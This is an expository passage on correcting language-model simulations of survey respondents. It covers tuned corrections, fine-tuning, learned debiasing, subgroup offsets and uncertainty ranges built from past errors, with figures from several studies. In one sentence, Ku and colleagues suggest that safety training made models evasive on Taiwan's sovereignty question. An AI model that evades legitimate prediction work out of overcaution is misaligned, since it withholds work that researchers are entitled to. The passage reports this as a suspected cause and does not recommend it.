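In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested corrections based on 100 human answers. Their three questions covered daily calorie intake, people's standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four fairly small models and four ways of simulating answers. The table gives averages over the three questions, with each error as a percentage of the true mean.

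| How the model simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, full correction | Error, tuned correction | Change in effective sample size, full | Change in effective sample size, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on the same survey's earlier answers | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | +2% |
| After training on other Pew questions | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | +1% |
| From demographic descriptions | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | +4% |
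| From descriptions based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | +7% |

The full correction, which uses the formula above, made the estimates less precise than the 100 human answers alone, because the models predicted individuals so poorly that subtracting their predictions added noise. The tuned correction first multiplies every prediction by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to keep the variance low. This number averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and only 0.05 for the question about the Supreme Court, so the final estimates depended almost entirely on the human answers. The low errors in the tuned column are therefore little evidence that the models predict well, since the plain average of 100 randomly chosen people's answers is also unbiased.

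Applying one correction to the whole population can make the estimates for some groups worse. For calorie intake, the overall correction reduced the error for men from 14% to 9% but increased it for women from 5% to 7%. If a model's estimates are 14 points too high for men and 4 points too high for women, subtracting the average error of 9 points leaves the estimate for men 5 points too high and makes the one for women 5 points too low. A researcher who wants estimates for both groups should correct each one with answers from that group.

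### Learning from other questions

Collecting new human answers to every question costs money, so researchers have also tried to learn from questions that people have already answered. One way is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on survey data. Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned models on earlier answers from the same survey. The uncorrected error was 7% for calorie intake, which the earlier data had also covered, and 34% and 63% for the two opinion questions, which were new. The calorie result was only slightly better than reusing people's answers from the previous day, which gave an error of 8%.

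They also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers on calorie intake between training and correction. The error was smallest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training increased precision but also bias.

Another approach is to give the model a person's answers to some questions and ask it to predict that person's answers to others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models this way, using 28 answers from each respondent in a Taiwanese election survey to predict 14 more. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, trained on about 960 other respondents.

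The models predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 67% on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The sovereignty question had eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still got 56% right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on this sensitive subject. Their prompts included the overall distribution of answers, so the experiment tests whether models can predict individuals' answers, not whether they can estimate a group's percentages.

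Learned debiasing leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate program to correct its answers. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model the same question several times, then give a small neural network the question, all the replies and, where relevant, a description of the person. The network learns from human answers how to turn the replies into a better prediction. The spread of the replies contains information that their average loses, but the network needs human data to learn what the spread means. The method reduced error by up to 58% for population averages. For individuals, the reduction reached 71% on a school mathematics test but only 24% and 27% on the two opinion surveys.

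Bang and colleagues had less success with a correction learned from about 200 other poll questions. Claude Fable 5.2's population estimates were worth about 30 respondents before the correction and 34 after it. Their worth rose to 54 when the prompt included real results from half of the same survey, but only to 31 when it included other pollsters' results from the same week. The gains were largest when the prompt included a question from the same series, such as a favourability rating of another politician, and were more than fivefold for the strongest models.

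### Why a correction may not carry over

A simple correction takes a related question with a known answer and subtracts the model's error on it from the estimate for the new question. If the errors on the two questions are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the mean squared error by

2(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the correction reduces the mean squared error to 40% of its original size. At 0.5 it leaves the error unchanged, and at 0.2 it increases the error by 60%. In Morris's test, correcting the zoning estimate by the model's 3-point error on Trump's approval would have raised the estimate from 59% to 62%, further from the true figure of 28%.

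Knowing a question's overall result makes it possible to estimate a subgroup's answer much more accurately, because models tend to make similar errors about the subgroup and the whole population. Suppose a model estimates 60% support among all adults and 66% among women, and a poll finds 50% among all adults. Keeping the model's 6-point gap gives 56% for women. In Bang and colleagues' polls, errors for subgroups and for the whole population had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89. This correction made Claude Fable 5.2's subgroup estimates as accurate as a poll of 116 respondents, up from 27, and including the overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163. The correction fails if the model gets the gap wrong, for example by exaggerating the difference between parties.

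Past errors can also show how uncertain a new estimate is. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, widen the range around a model's estimate according to its errors on questions that people have already answered. Suppose there are 33 past errors and the 30th smallest is 12 points. If the new question is effectively another random draw from the same pool, there is at least a 30 in 34 chance (88%) that the model's error on it is 12 points or less. An estimate of 66% then becomes a range from 54% to 78%. Tan and Zrnic tested their method on Americans' ratings of how warmly they feel towards groups such as Muslims and Republicans, using errors from the previous survey wave. The widened ranges contained the true averages about as often as intended, while ranges calculated by treating simulated answers as real were much too narrow.

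Tan and Zrnic call the condition behind this guarantee task exchangeability. It is plausible for the next wave of a regular survey, but much less so when a researcher uses a model because a proposal is new or a group is hard to reach. In those cases, the past questions come mostly from familiar subjects and well-studied groups. Gong and colleagues' formula for predicting errors has a similar limit, because it also relies on human answers to comparable questions.

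If a survey has a fixed budget, asking a few people every question reduces the need to apply corrections from the questions people answered to those they weren't asked. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of allocating an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was equivalent to interviewing 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half of the questions, and using their answers to help the model estimate the rest, was equivalent to interviewing 72. Asking every question was also better for the other five models they tested.
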